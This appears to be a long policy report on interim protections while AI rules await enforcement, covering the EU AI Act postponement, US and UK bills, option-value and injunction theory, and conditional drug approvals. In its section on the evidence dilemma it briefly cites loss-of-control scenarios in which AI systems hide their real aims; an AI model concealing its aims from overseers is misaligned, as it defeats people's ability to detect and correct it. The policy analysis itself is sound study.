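# Interim protections between known AI risks and binding rules

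## Why AI rules take effect years after the risks are known

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) often start to apply years after lawmakers have identified the risks those laws address. For example, employers use software to rank job applicants, and a poor ranking can keep an applicant from getting the job. The European Union classed such software as high-risk in its 2024 AI Act and gave companies until 2 August 2026 to meet the requirements for it. Shortly before that date, the EU moved the deadline to 2 December 2027.

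The implementation gap is the time from when a risk is recognized, or a law is passed, until authorities can enforce the rule. During that time, regulators can use interim protections, which are any measures intended to reduce a known risk until a permanent binding rule applies. Drug, chemical and financial regulators have used them for decades. Some of these measures protected people, while others did little or lasted long after the reason for them had gone.

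### The EU timetable and its postponement

*AI Act*, the European Commission's public guide to the law, points out that people often cannot find out why an AI system reached a decision, so an applicant rejected by hiring software may struggle to show unfair treatment. The Commission, the EU's executive body, considers the protection under existing law insufficient. The Act's high-risk duties are meant to fill this gap. Companies that supply a high-risk system must manage its risks, check their data for bias and complete a conformity assessment, a procedure for showing that the product meets the rules.

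The Commission proposed the Act in 2021, and it came into force on 1 August 2024, with its parts applying from different dates. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and set the current dates. The European Parliament and the Council of member states' governments signed it on 8 July 2026. It came into force on 27 July, six days before the duties for hiring software would have applied.

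| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on practices such as social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models (models able to do many different tasks, such as those behind chatbots), at first without fines; rules on governance and penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules; enforcement starts for the rules that apply |
| 2 December 2026 | Added ban on "nudification" apps; duty to mark AI-generated content for systems on sale before August 2026 |
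| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit scoring (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products (originally 2 August 2027) |

The duties for hiring software will therefore start forty months after the Act entered into force. Lawmakers originally planned a gap of twenty-four months to give companies and authorities time to prepare, and the postponement added sixteen.

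The lawmakers gave their reasons in recital 40, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the regulation's articles. Technical standards and official guidance were late, and so was the creation of the national authorities that would supervise companies. They argued that keeping the 2026 date would have jeopardized the rules' effectiveness and raised compliance costs by more than was justified.

According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies in May 2023 for standards on high-risk systems. They missed a first deadline in April 2025 and a second in August. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. Armangau's *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027* quotes the head of the TIC Council, a trade association of product-testing firms, who complained that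 many member states had missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their national authorities. Without those authorities, governments cannot designate the outside bodies that carry out some conformity assessments.

It is less clear that these facts required such a long delay. A company that follows a harmonised standard published in the EU's Official Journal is legally presumed to comply with the Act. Without a standard, a company can still work from the Act's text, but it must work out for itself what will satisfy an inspector. That is possible but expensive and uncertain, especially for a small firm. In Recital 40, the lawmakers set out the cost of keeping the date but did not estimate the harm that sixteen more months without the duties might do to job applicants.

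Critics of the postponement point to industry lobbying. *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back of digital rights* (January 2026), by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, compares the Commission's proposals with technology companies' lobbying papers. It concludes that delay was a central demand of a year-long campaign backed by the Trump administration. DigitalEurope, a trade association, had asked for a delay of at least twelve months after publication of the relevant standards, and Meta wanted a pause so that lawmakers could reform the Act. The groups put the digital industry's yearly lobbying budget at €151 million, up from €113 million in 2023. *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) cites their figures for Commission meetings in 2025, of which business groups accounted for 69% and non-governmental organisations for 16%.

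The companies have mostly not replied. The Business and Human Rights Centre's page *EU*, which collects answers to such accusations, lists "No Response" for Google, Meta and Microsoft. The rejections on the page mainly concern a later report about a different law.

The comparison of texts shows that industry got much of what it asked for, but not that the Commission acted because industry asked. Officials could see for themselves that the missing standards were a reason for delay. The late standards may have made a delay defensible, while lobbying may have helped make it the preferred remedy over, say, a shorter extension or emergency guidance. Lawmakers gave industry less than it wanted on one point, because they set calendar dates. Under DigitalEurope's formula, the twelve months would still not have begun for most of the standards in October 2026. Calendar dates are firmer, but they can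 still be postponed, as the 2026 deadline was.

Not all the critics want the duties sooner. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. On this view, the amendments were largely cosmetic and only gave Brussels more time. If Raposo is right, the extra months do little to help anyone, because companies will face the same excessive duties afterward.

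### Three stages of the gap

The implementation gap can occur at three stages: when a risk is known but no law exists, when a law has passed but does not yet apply, and when a law applies but nobody enforces it. The stage affects both what a regulator can do and what it can justify.

The United States is at the earliest stage of making rules for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups cited incidents involving AI systems over the summer and several whistleblower accounts. They argued that voluntary agreements would keep falling short until Congress added binding standards. By early December Congress had three serious bills before it and had passed none. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations, and give the government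 power to block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, while the FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards.

They judge the third, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, to be the strongest. Even if Congress passed it at once, most of its measures would not take effect until 18 months later. The exception is an interim protection, available almost immediately, that would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders halting a model.

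Some proposals would have widened the American gap. In June 2026, members of Congress Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte published a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, as Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). None of the three December bills would override stronger state laws.

Britain is at the same stage for a different reason. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reported in October that the government was struggling to agree how far AI rules should go and which risks they should cover. The government has put an international principle first. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), a statement from the Prime Minister's Office, Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems. His proposed "Manchester Compact" would call for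 human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes in *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). The government also plans legislation, but neither the compact nor the planned law currently imposes any duty on British companies.

The EU's high-risk duties are at the middle stage, where a law exists but does not yet apply. A law can still be replaced at this stage, as happened in the US state of Colorado. Colorado passed a broad AI law in May 2024 that was due to start in February 2026, and legislators later moved the date to 30 June 2026. *Colorado's AI Landscape*, by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, describes a federal legal challenge and heavy criticism from industry. State senators introduced a replacement on 1 May 2026 and the governor signed it on 14 May, so the 2024 law never took effect.

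Colorado's new law applies from 1 January 2027 and covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about people, including employment decisions. According to the official summary, the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), an employer that uses such a tool in rejecting an applicant must explain the tool's role within 30 days, and the applicant may ask for a human to review the decision. Applicants lost protections that applied before the decision. The law firm Goodwin, in *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), lists impact assessments among the duties that legislators dropped. It also links the repeal to a wider worry about overregulation, which it sees in the federal government's efforts to override state AI laws and in the EU's agreement to postpone its own.

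A law can also apply before anyone can punish a breach. The EU AI Act's first bans took effect in February 2025, six months before its rules on penalties. Providers of general-purpose models had legal duties from August 2025, but the Commission could not fine them for the first year. Companies had no national supervisor under the Act in member states that had not named an authority.

Interim measures are easier to justify once a law has passed. Before any law exists, a regulator that restricts a product acts on its own reading of the risk, and opponents can fairly object that the legislature has not decided the matter. That objection is much weaker after a law passes, because elected lawmakers have concluded that the risk warrants a rule, and only timing and cost remain in dispute. A regulator can also then ask companies to comply early, because they know what their duties will be. The Commission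 does this through its AI Pact, a voluntary scheme that invites companies to meet the Act's key duties before they apply. When a law applies but nobody enforces it, authorities mostly lack staff, powers or will, and a new interim measure may not fix any of these.

### The instruments

Four instruments make up most of the record. One is conditional approval, which lets a company sell a product on incomplete evidence if it supplies the missing evidence later. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, can approve a cancer drug because it shrinks tumours. Tumour shrinkage is a surrogate measure, an early indicator that stands in for the outcome that matters, such as survival. The company must then complete a confirmatory study to show that the drug benefits patients.

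A sunset clause ends a law or rule on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. Colorado's new law contains one that favours companies. Until 1 January 2030, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation, if it can be fixed, before suing. A moratorium is a temporary halt to an activity while researchers gather evidence or officials write rules. In 1974 leading biologists called for a halt to certain genetic-engineering experiments, and a conference the next year agreed on precautions under which most of the work could resume. Interim guidance is official advice, with no legal force of its own, on what to do before a rule exists. The AI Pact is similar.

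Regulators can also ease the change for companies in two ways that don't reduce any risk. Under enforcement discretion, a regulator announces that it will not enforce an existing rule for a time. In 2017 the Food and Drug Administration announced that e-cigarettes already on sale could stay on the market for years before their makers had to apply for the authorisation the law required. Grandfathering exempts products or firms already in the market from a new rule. Under the EU Act, a hiring tool that reaches the market before 2 December 2027 can remain exempt from the high-risk duties until its design changes significantly. Legislators rarely debate either as a policy in its own right, though both can determine who is protected and when.

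### Judging an interim protection

The most important test of an interim protection is whether it reduced harm compared with what would have happened without it. This is hard to judge because a company that signs a voluntary pledge may have meant to behave well anyway, and users of a halted product may switch to a worse one.

Some temporary measures deserve to become permanent because later evidence supported them. Others survive through neglect or because somebody profits from them. This is called entrenchment, when a temporary measure, or the advantage it gives someone, outlasts the reason for it. A measure can also fail by lapsing while the danger remains.

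An interim rule may favour firms already in the market by sparing them a cost that later entrants must pay. The rule can still be justified, since it may save lives while enriching those firms, but it gives them a reason to keep the temporary arrangement going.

Researchers use different kinds of evidence to study different questions about interim protections. Cohort studies can take every drug that a regulator approved conditionally over some years and count how many companies finished the confirmatory studies they promised, but they can't show what a stricter regulator would have achieved. Government auditors can read an agency's files and find permits that it forgot to review. Experiments, in which officials assign a temporary rule to some firms at random, give the best evidence of cause and effect, but they are rare. The next best evidence comes from natural experiments, which compare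 groups that events, rather than researchers, exposed to different rules. Legislative records show whether lawmakers reconsidered an expiring law or renewed it by habit. Moratoria are too few for statistical analysis, so historians study them case by case. Researchers assess voluntary guidance by checking company conduct against the advice, and effects on competition by looking at prices, market shares and the number of new entrants. Regulators began issuing emergency orders against chatbots only in 2023, so it is too early to know how well such measures work over time in AI, while older fields have decades of results.

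## Theory: when it is right to act before the evidence is complete

### The evidence dilemma

A regulator considering an interim protection has to decide before most of the evidence exists. Acting early may lock in a bad policy, and waiting may leave people exposed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment written for governments, calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, evidence about new risks emerges slowly, and companies hold much of it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) presents California's disclosure law as a way to ease the dilemma by producing evidence for later policy.

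The dilemma is harder for some risks than for others. The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), discusses scenarios in which people lose control of AI systems. If AI progresses very fast and systems often hide their real aims, waiting until the risk is clear may not leave enough time for the technical work needed to prevent it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Google DeepMind researchers, rejects waiting for conclusive evidence where the harm would be severe, but defers some risks until more is known about the relevant capabilities. It argues that deferral is safe because AI capabilities do not usually jump suddenly, so developers should foresee a danger before it arrives. A reader who expects sudden jumps has reason to defer much less.

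Researchers also disagree about how much evidence a government should need before it acts. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that insisting on strong evidence first can make evidence harder to gather, because companies need not share what they know if no rule requires it. The same paper quotes seventeen researchers who want a high standard of evidence where policymakers pursue "highly committal policy". Even on weak evidence, those researchers could accept a rule that makes companies report incidents, because it commits a government to very little. The two sides disagree mainly about measures that are hard to undo, and economists have studied that problem since the 1970s.

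### Irreversible harm and irreversible rules

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in a separate paper the same year, asked what an official should do when a choice is permanent and its consequences are uncertain. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the model in its simplest form. An official can preserve or develop a piece of land in either of two periods, but development is permanent. The official learns what each use is worth at the start of the second period.

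Some invented numbers show how it works. Suppose that in the second period development is worth 60, while preservation will turn out to be worth either 100 or nothing, with equal chances. An official who decides at once compares 60 with the average of 50 and develops. An official who waits will preserve the land if it proves to be worth 100 and develop it otherwise, which gives an average of 80. The difference of 20 is the option value, the gain from keeping a choice open until information arrives. In symbols, where B₀ is the second-period value of preserved land and B₁ that of developed land, it is

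E[max(B₀, B₁)] − max(E[B₀], E[B₁]),

where E means the average over the possible outcomes. This quantity can never be negative. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the official gives up less than 20 by not developing in the first period.

Waiting helps only if the official will know more in the second period than in the first, as Fisher and the OECD, in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis, both point out.

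An irreversible harm works like development in this model. If a product may do permanent damage, and researchers will soon know whether it does, holding it back preserves the choice of whether to release it. But a rule can have irreversible costs too. In *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, Pindyck (1998) notes that environmental damage may be permanent, which favours acting now, but that policies also impose sunk costs, which favour waiting. Sunk costs are money that nobody can recover if the policy proves unnecessary, such as the price of equipment that power stations must install.

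Pindyck measures the second force in a model where a government can make one permanent cut in pollution and cannot recover any of the cost. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the government should make the cut once the expected damage avoided equals the cost. If the future cost of the damage is uncertain, it should wait until the expected damage avoided reaches γ/(γ − 1) times the cost of the cut, where γ is a number above 1 that falls as uncertainty grows. If damage has no upward or downward trend, the discount rate is 4% a year and the cost of the damage fluctuates by about 20% a year, γ is 2, so the expected damage avoided must be twice the cost of the cut.

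That is a strong argument against permanent rules made in haste, but a much weaker one against temporary rules, because Pindyck assumes the government can't reverse its decision. If a regulator orders a company to switch off a feature for six months, the company can later restore it, so much less of the cost is sunk. If the regulator makes the company rebuild its product, the cost is sunk even if the order expires. The length of a measure is a poor guide to how reversible it is.

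Economists have also found that expecting to learn more does not always justify caution. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, studied a product whose harm builds up with use, such as a substance that accumulates in the body. They asked whether society should use less of it today because scientists will know more later. Better information has two opposing effects. It lets people avoid the worst outcomes, so they expect to be better off and have less reason to hold back now. It also makes future choices vary more with what scientists learn, which gives a cautious society a reason to hold back.

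The second effect outweighs the first only if prudence is more than twice risk aversion. Both are defined from the utility function v, which gives people's satisfaction at each level of consumption. Risk aversion, −v″/v′, measures how much people dislike a gamble. Prudence, −v‴/v″, measures how much extra they save when their future becomes riskier. For a common family of utility functions, the condition holds only when relative risk aversion (risk aversion multiplied by consumption) is below 1. Published estimates of it range from 0.1 to 100, so nobody can say with confidence whether the condition holds.

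In one simulation in Gollier and Treich's *Option Value and Precaution*, with relative risk aversion of 0.5, better information cuts today's best level of consumption from 10 to 4, or to below 2 if the accumulated stock cannot be reduced later. With relative risk aversion of 2, better information can raise today's consumption. Gollier and Treich conclude that the case for precaution has "a weak economic basis" once these other effects are included. The option-value argument still holds where a harm is permanent and the alternatives are simple, such as build or don't build, but it is much less secure for a harm that accumulates gradually.

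Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, warns that there is no easy formula for setting environmental policy under uncertainty. Damage may be slight up to some threshold and catastrophic beyond it, and often nobody knows where the threshold lies. He accepts that this favours earlier and stronger intervention but says it does not determine how much earlier or stronger.

### Learning by waiting and learning by use

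These models assume that information arrives with time. That assumption is contested for AI, because some harms may appear only when many people use a system.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a society that learns about a technology's risks over time. In the model, the society should adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. If the damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt the technology more slowly.

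In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) reaches a different answer by assuming instead that the chance of detecting a harm equals the share of the economy that has adopted the technology, so nobody learns anything without use. His model has two periods. Suppose that full use brings a benefit of 1 per period and, if the technology is harmful, damage of 3, and that second-period gains count for 0.9 as much as first-period gains. Without learning, adoption is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is below 33%. If society can learn from use and withdraw the technology, adoption is worthwhile up to about 49%, because the information gained for the second period can justify an expected loss in the first.

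The advantage shrinks when society can't withdraw the technology. With a 30% chance of harm, the best first-period level of adoption in the same example drops from 100% to about 59%. Gans's model therefore supports limited release over a ban when use is the only source of evidence, even if the release is permanent. But the model treats harm as proportional to use, so it does not cover a catastrophe that a single system could cause.

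Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both kinds of learning. In their model, a company knows more than the regulator, gains more than society if the technology succeeds or suffers less if it fails, and cannot undo what it has scaled up. Their solution is an "adaptive speed limit", a cap on how far the company may scale up in each period, which the regulator revises as information comes in. They prove that no other rule gives a better guaranteed result across everything the company might know and all the interests the model allows it to have. The company may use its private knowledge to go slower than the cap, which helps society, but not to go faster.

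They also prove that the speed limit is the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator would always want to stick to later. This is useful for interim protections, because a promise to relax a measure is worth little if the regulator will have reasons to break it. But the model assumes that the regulator cares only about society's welfare, so it leaves out a common cause of entrenchment, the fear of being blamed for lifting a rule.

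Time also matters because people can use it to make a technology safer. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a model of pauses in AI development, the value of a month's pause depends on how productive safety work is, which nobody knows in advance. A later pause can also achieve more than an early one in this model. Under any of these models, a moratorium has little value if nobody does safety research during it.

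### How courts decide before a trial

Judges face a similar problem whenever someone asks for a preliminary injunction, an order that stops a party from doing something until the trial. The judge must act on an incomplete record, and either mistake may cause harm that nobody can repair afterwards. The law professor John Leubsdorf proposed in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1978 that judges should aim to minimise the irreparable loss of rights that a hasty decision may cause. Posner (1986), in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, turned the idea into a formula for a federal appeals court. A judge should grant the injunction only if

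P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd.

P is the probability that the plaintiff, the party asking for the order, will win at trial. Hp is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the judge refuses the order, and Hd is the irreparable harm to the defendant, the party the order would restrain, if the judge grants it. The judge adds harm to outsiders to Hp if refusing the order would cause it, and to Hd if granting the order would. The left side is the expected harm from wrongly refusing the order, and the right side is the expected harm from wrongly granting it.

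Under the formula, a court should grant the order if P, the plaintiff's chance of winning, exceeds Hd / (Hp + Hd), where Hp is the harm to the plaintiff if the order is refused and Hd is the harm to the defendant if it is granted. If refusal would hurt the plaintiff four times as much as the order would hurt the defendant, any chance of winning above 20% is enough. A regulator can reason in the same way, with people at risk in the plaintiff's place and the company in the defendant's. A weak case can justify an interim protection only when the harm it prevents is much larger than the harm it does.

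The case shows how an interim order can seriously harm the company it binds. Hospital Products, a small maker of surgical staplers, tried to drop American Hospital Supply, its much larger distributor. The trial judge ordered it to keep honouring the contract. The distributor's losses counted as irreparable mainly because the manufacturer was insolvent and could not have paid damages later. Two months after the order, Hospital Products filed for bankruptcy. It was already in serious financial trouble, so it is unclear how much the order contributed. The appeals court upheld the order, but Judge Swygert dissented, arguing that it may have helped destroy one of only two companies making such staplers.

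Swygert also objected that the majority never put a number on P, Hp or Hd and that nobody could. Posner had conceded that judges usually cannot quantify these factors, but he offered the formula as a way to organise the traditional test, in which a judge considers irreparable harm, the balance of harms, the chance of success and the public interest. Other judges were unenthusiastic. Judge Will wrote separately in the Seventh Circuit's *Ball Memorial Hospital, Inc. v. Mutual Hospital Insurance* that the formula was dictum, a remark not needed to decide the earlier case, and that the court had since reaffirmed the traditional test.

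The formula is still a good check on reasoning because a judge who uses it must consider both mistakes, but it is less helpful once the order is in place. Courts then have safeguards that regulators often lack. A plaintiff normally posts a bond, $5 million in this case, from which the defendant can recover losses if the order proves wrong. The defendant can ask the judge to lift the order at any time, and the order ends with the trial. Posner nevertheless noted that the injunction could in theory last for years because the contract was renewable. A company under an interim safety rule usually has no bond to claim against and no trial date, so it may lose more from a wrong decision.

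### Provisional measures in food law

Article 7 of Regulation 178/2002, the basis of EU food law, allows officials to take provisional measures when they have assessed the available information and found that harm to health is possible, but scientific uncertainty remains. The measures must be proportionate and restrict trade no more than necessary. Officials must review them within a reasonable time, which depends on the risk and on the kind of information needed to resolve the uncertainty.

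The leading case on how much evidence officials must have began shortly before that regulation. In December 1998 the Council withdrew permission to use virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to animal feed to speed growth. It feared that bacteria in animals would become resistant and pass the resistance on to people. Pfizer, the only manufacturer, sued. The Council's position was awkward because the EU's own scientific committee on animal nutrition had found no immediate risk to public health.

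In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (Case T-13/99, 2002), the EU's Court of First Instance upheld the ban. The judges ruled that officials may act before science has fully demonstrated a risk if the scientific data available at the time adequately support it, but not if the risk is purely hypothetical. Officials may depart from their scientific advisers' opinion if they give reasons of comparable scientific weight. The judges also treated weighing costs and benefits as part of the proportionality test.

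In the formula's terms, the *Pfizer* judgment sets a minimum for P, so speculation is not enough, however terrible the outcome. Posner's inequality has no minimum, so a tiny probability could justify an order if the possible harm were large enough. The two approaches could lead to opposite decisions on risks such as loss of control over AI, where direct evidence is scarce and the possible harm is extreme. A lawyer following *Pfizer* would first ask what evidence of the risk exists from experiments or incidents.

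Similarly, Article 5.7 of the World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health lets a government adopt a provisional measure when scientific evidence is insufficient, if it relies on the pertinent information available. The government must then seek the additional information needed for a more objective assessment, and must review the measure within a reasonable period.

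Trade judges have enforced these duties. Japan required foreign growers to test their pest treatments separately on each variety of fruit before it would admit that variety. In *Japan – Measures Affecting Agricultural Products* (1999), the WTO's Appellate Body held that a provisional measure must satisfy every condition in Article 5.7. Japan failed because it had not sought the necessary information, which would have been fairly easy to collect, and had not reviewed its rule in a reasonable time. In a 2006 dispute over genetically modified crops, a WTO panel rejected bans by several EU countries because enough evidence existed for a proper risk assessment, and Article 5.7 applies only when evidence is insufficient.

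Neither text covers hiring software or chatbots, but both address a concern that option value raises. If a government justifies a measure by expecting more information, it should have to obtain that information. Their weak point is the phrase "reasonable period", which sets no deadline. Years can pass after a rule loses its justification before another country brings a complaint, and companies cannot bring one at the WTO.

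### Does precaution forbid everything?

Some critics think the idea of precaution is incoherent. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle, under which any possible danger justifies regulation, would forbid every course of action, including doing nothing. Slow drug approval, for example, protects patients from unsafe medicines but also denies them useful ones. Abandoning nuclear power may mean burning more coal. He argued that people think the principle gives guidance only because they notice some risks and overlook others.

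The objection is valid against the strong principle, and it applies directly to AI. Employers who lose access to a hiring tool may switch to a more biased substitute, so an estimate of the harm a measure prevents must subtract the harm that substitutes cause.

Most legal versions of the precautionary principle are weaker. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, which Gollier and colleagues quote, a lack of full certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of "serious and irreversible damage". This removes one excuse for delay but leaves a government to compare the options. Sunstein accepts weak versions of this kind but complains that they settle very little. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), the philosopher Daniel Steel argues that a version strong enough to recommend a precaution must not also forbid it because of its side effects. Anyone using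 the principle must therefore adjust how much evidence counts as enough until some option passes. This avoids contradiction, though two careful people could still set the level of evidence differently.

A more practical objection to acting early is that AI's benefits are concrete while its gravest risks are speculative. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which argues that states have a duty to regulate AI, describes and rejects this view. It quotes critics who would postpone regulation until regulators "enjoy greater knowledge". Waiting is sound if that knowledge will come without regulation and the harm can be repaired. If either condition fails, waiting is as much a gamble as regulating.

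Gollier and Treich warn in *Precautionary principle* that interest groups can exploit a lack of evidence to promote their own aims, including protection from foreign competitors. No definition of the principle can remove this risk. The duty to seek evidence and review the measure is the best legal defence against this, because a pretext is harder to maintain when someone must keep testing it.

### A worked example

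The considerations above fit into a simple calculation. Imagine that a regulator suspects an AI product of harming people, that a permanent rule will apply in sixteen months, and that an interim protection is available now. It should act if

p·h·e·T > c·T + q·L.

The left side is the harm the measure is expected to prevent. The right side is the cost of running it plus the expected loss if it wrongly becomes permanent. All the values are invented, and the last column gives the point at which the measure stops being worthwhile if nothing else changes.

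| Symbol | Meaning | Value | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the risk is real | 0.3 | 0.275 |
| h | Harm per month if the risk is real | 10 million | 9.2 million |
| e | Share of the harm that the measure prevents | 0.5 | 0.46 |
| T | Months until the permanent rule applies | 16 | 12 |
| c | Cost of the measure per month | 1 million | 1.125 million |
| q | Chance that the measure sticks wrongly | 0.2 | 0.27 |
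| L | Loss if it does | 30 million | 40 million |

The expected benefit is 0.3 × 10 × 0.5 × 16 = 24 million. Running the measure costs 16 million and the risk of entrenchment adds 0.2 × 30 = 6 million, which leaves a net gain of 2 million. The regulator should therefore act, but a small error in almost any of the estimates would reverse the decision. For example, the gain turns negative if q, the probability of entrenchment, exceeds about 0.27. If the gap were shorter than a year, the measure would not prevent enough harm to justify the risk of entrenchment.

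Posner's formula would favor the regulator more than this example does. It counts the defendant's losses only if the defendant was in the right, so it would include the running cost only in the 70% of cases where the risk is not real, which reduces it from 16 million to 11.2 million. The example counts the full cost because a company spends the money whether or not its product is dangerous.

Now suppose the measure also produces evidence. It might require the company to keep records and let researchers study them, so that after six months the regulator knows whether the risk is real. If the risk is not real, the regulator lifts the measure. The running cost is then 16 million with probability 0.3 and 6 million with probability 0.7, an average of 9 million. The net gain rises from 2 million to 24 − 9 − 6 = 9 million, and the measure is worthwhile as long as q is below 0.5.

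This does not yet show that acting now is best, because the regulator could also wait. If the same evidence would arrive after six months without any measure, the regulator could act then, and only if the risk proved real. There is a 0.3 probability that it would, in which case the measure would prevent 50 million of harm over the remaining ten months and cost 10 million. Assuming that a measure adopted on good evidence cannot wrongly stay in place, the expected gain from waiting is 0.3 × 40 = 12 million, which is 3 million more than from acting now. Acting now would be better only if q were below 0.1.

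If a regulator can get the evidence only by imposing the measure, waiting produces none and the regulator should act. This adds a third option, learning from the rule itself, to the earlier choice between learning by waiting and learning by use. A fairly small chance of harm can justify an interim protection that reveals something nobody would otherwise find out, but one that reveals nothing needs a strong case based on the harm it prevents.

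The theory does not provide values for these variables, and e, q and L are the hardest to estimate. Estimates of p and h can draw on incidents and laboratory tests, and companies can report much of c. Estimating e requires working out what would have happened without the measure. Studies of how often temporary laws persist give a starting point for q, but q covers only wrongful persistence. L is harder still to estimate because it includes losses from products that nobody developed and competitors that never entered the market.

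## Cohort studies: conditional approval of drugs

Conditional drug approvals since the 1990s provide a long record of cases for studying how often temporary measures outlast their justification, which cannot be determined from theory. Researchers have followed whole cohorts of these drugs, including obscure ones, to see how many passed their later tests, how many left the market and how long each decision took.

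### The American and European routes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) created its conditional approval route, accelerated approval, in 1992, when ordinary trials were keeping treatments from patients with HIV, some of whom would die before the trials ended. According to *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026), the agency used the route 278 times up to 2021, and cancer drugs came to account for a large share of these approvals.

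A company first shows in a trial that its drug improves a surrogate measure. For a cancer drug this is usually the response rate, the share of patients whose tumours shrink by a set amount. The disease must be serious, the drug must offer an advantage over existing treatments, and FDA reviewers must judge the surrogate "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The agency then approves the drug for a specific use, called an indication, and doctors can prescribe it at once.

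The company must then complete a confirmatory study. If the results satisfy the FDA, the agency converts the approval to a regular one. If the study fails, or the company does not pursue it diligently, the approval continues until someone acts. The FDA may withdraw approval for that use, although the drug can stay on sale for its other uses.

The European Union has offered conditional marketing authorisation since 2006. *Balancing ethical norms and duties for the introduction of new medicines* (Maksimova, van Thiel and colleagues, 2024) lists four tests for granting it. The medicine's benefits must outweigh its risks on the evidence so far. The company must be likely to supply full data in good time. The medicine must meet a need that existing treatments don't, and the benefit of having it now must exceed the risk of acting on incomplete data. The company is then legally required to complete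 the remaining studies. Each year it reports on them and applies to renew the authorisation, and it can receive a standard authorisation once it has met all its obligations.

A European conditional authorisation lapses unless the company renews it, whereas Canada's regulator must act to revoke one, as *Lessons from Canada's notice of compliance with conditions policy* (McPhail, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) points out. The American route works like Canada's. The paper reviewed 148 drugs that Canada authorised conditionally between 1998 and 2021 and recommended automatic expiry.

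### What became of the drugs

The main figures come from three cohorts. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* (Tibau, Cliff and colleagues, 2025) covers 167 cancer indications that received accelerated approval from the FDA from 1992 to 2022. Ian Liu and colleagues at Harvard studied 46 cancer indications approved this way from 2013 to 2017, a period chosen so that every company had had more than five years to finish its study. The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) reported their results in *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Showed Clinical Benefit* (2024). For Europe, *Conditional approval of oncology medicines in Europe (2017–2022)* (Urroz-Elizalde, Moraga-Alapont and colleagues, 2026) covers all 26 cancer medicines that received conditional authorisation in that period.

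| Cohort | Status at | Converted | Withdrawn | Still conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 167 US indications, 1992–2022 (Tibau and colleagues) | August 2024 | 61% | 19% | 20% |
| 46 US indications, 2013–2017 (Liu and colleagues) | Median of 6.3 years after approval | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| 26 EU medicines, 2017–2022 (Urroz-Elizalde and colleagues) | March 2025 | 38.5% | 7.7% | 53.8% |

The evidence behind the first approvals was thin. Among the 133 American indications that had reached a decision, 84% had relied on response rate. In 68%, the main trial had no comparison group, and the median trial had 130 patients. Of the 31 withdrawals, twelve followed a finding of no benefit and ten followed concerns about safety or effectiveness. In the other nine, the company never produced the confirmatory data it had promised.

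Liu and colleagues counted a benefit only if confirmatory trials showed that patients lived longer or had a better quality of life. Only 43% of the 46 indications met that standard, although the FDA had converted the approvals of 29 (63%). At least nine of the converted indications had therefore shown neither benefit.

The FDA converted 48 of the approvals from 2013 to 2023. It based 40% of these conversions on longer survival and 44% on progression-free survival, the time before a cancer grows or the patient dies, which is itself often a surrogate measure. Most of the others relied on tumour response, and in one case the FDA converted the approval despite a negative trial. Edward Cliff, the study's senior researcher, warned that the agency gives up much of its leverage at conversion, because it then becomes harder to make a company finish further trials or to remove the drug.

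There is a case for the FDA's leniency. Kaltenboeck and colleagues note that patients in a trial's comparison group often switch to the new drug when their cancer grows, which can hide a gain in survival. Studies were still running for seven of Liu's 46 indications, so the share with a proven benefit may rise. But a regulator that accepts a second surrogate in place of the first still doesn't know whether the drug has the benefit that the condition was meant to confirm.

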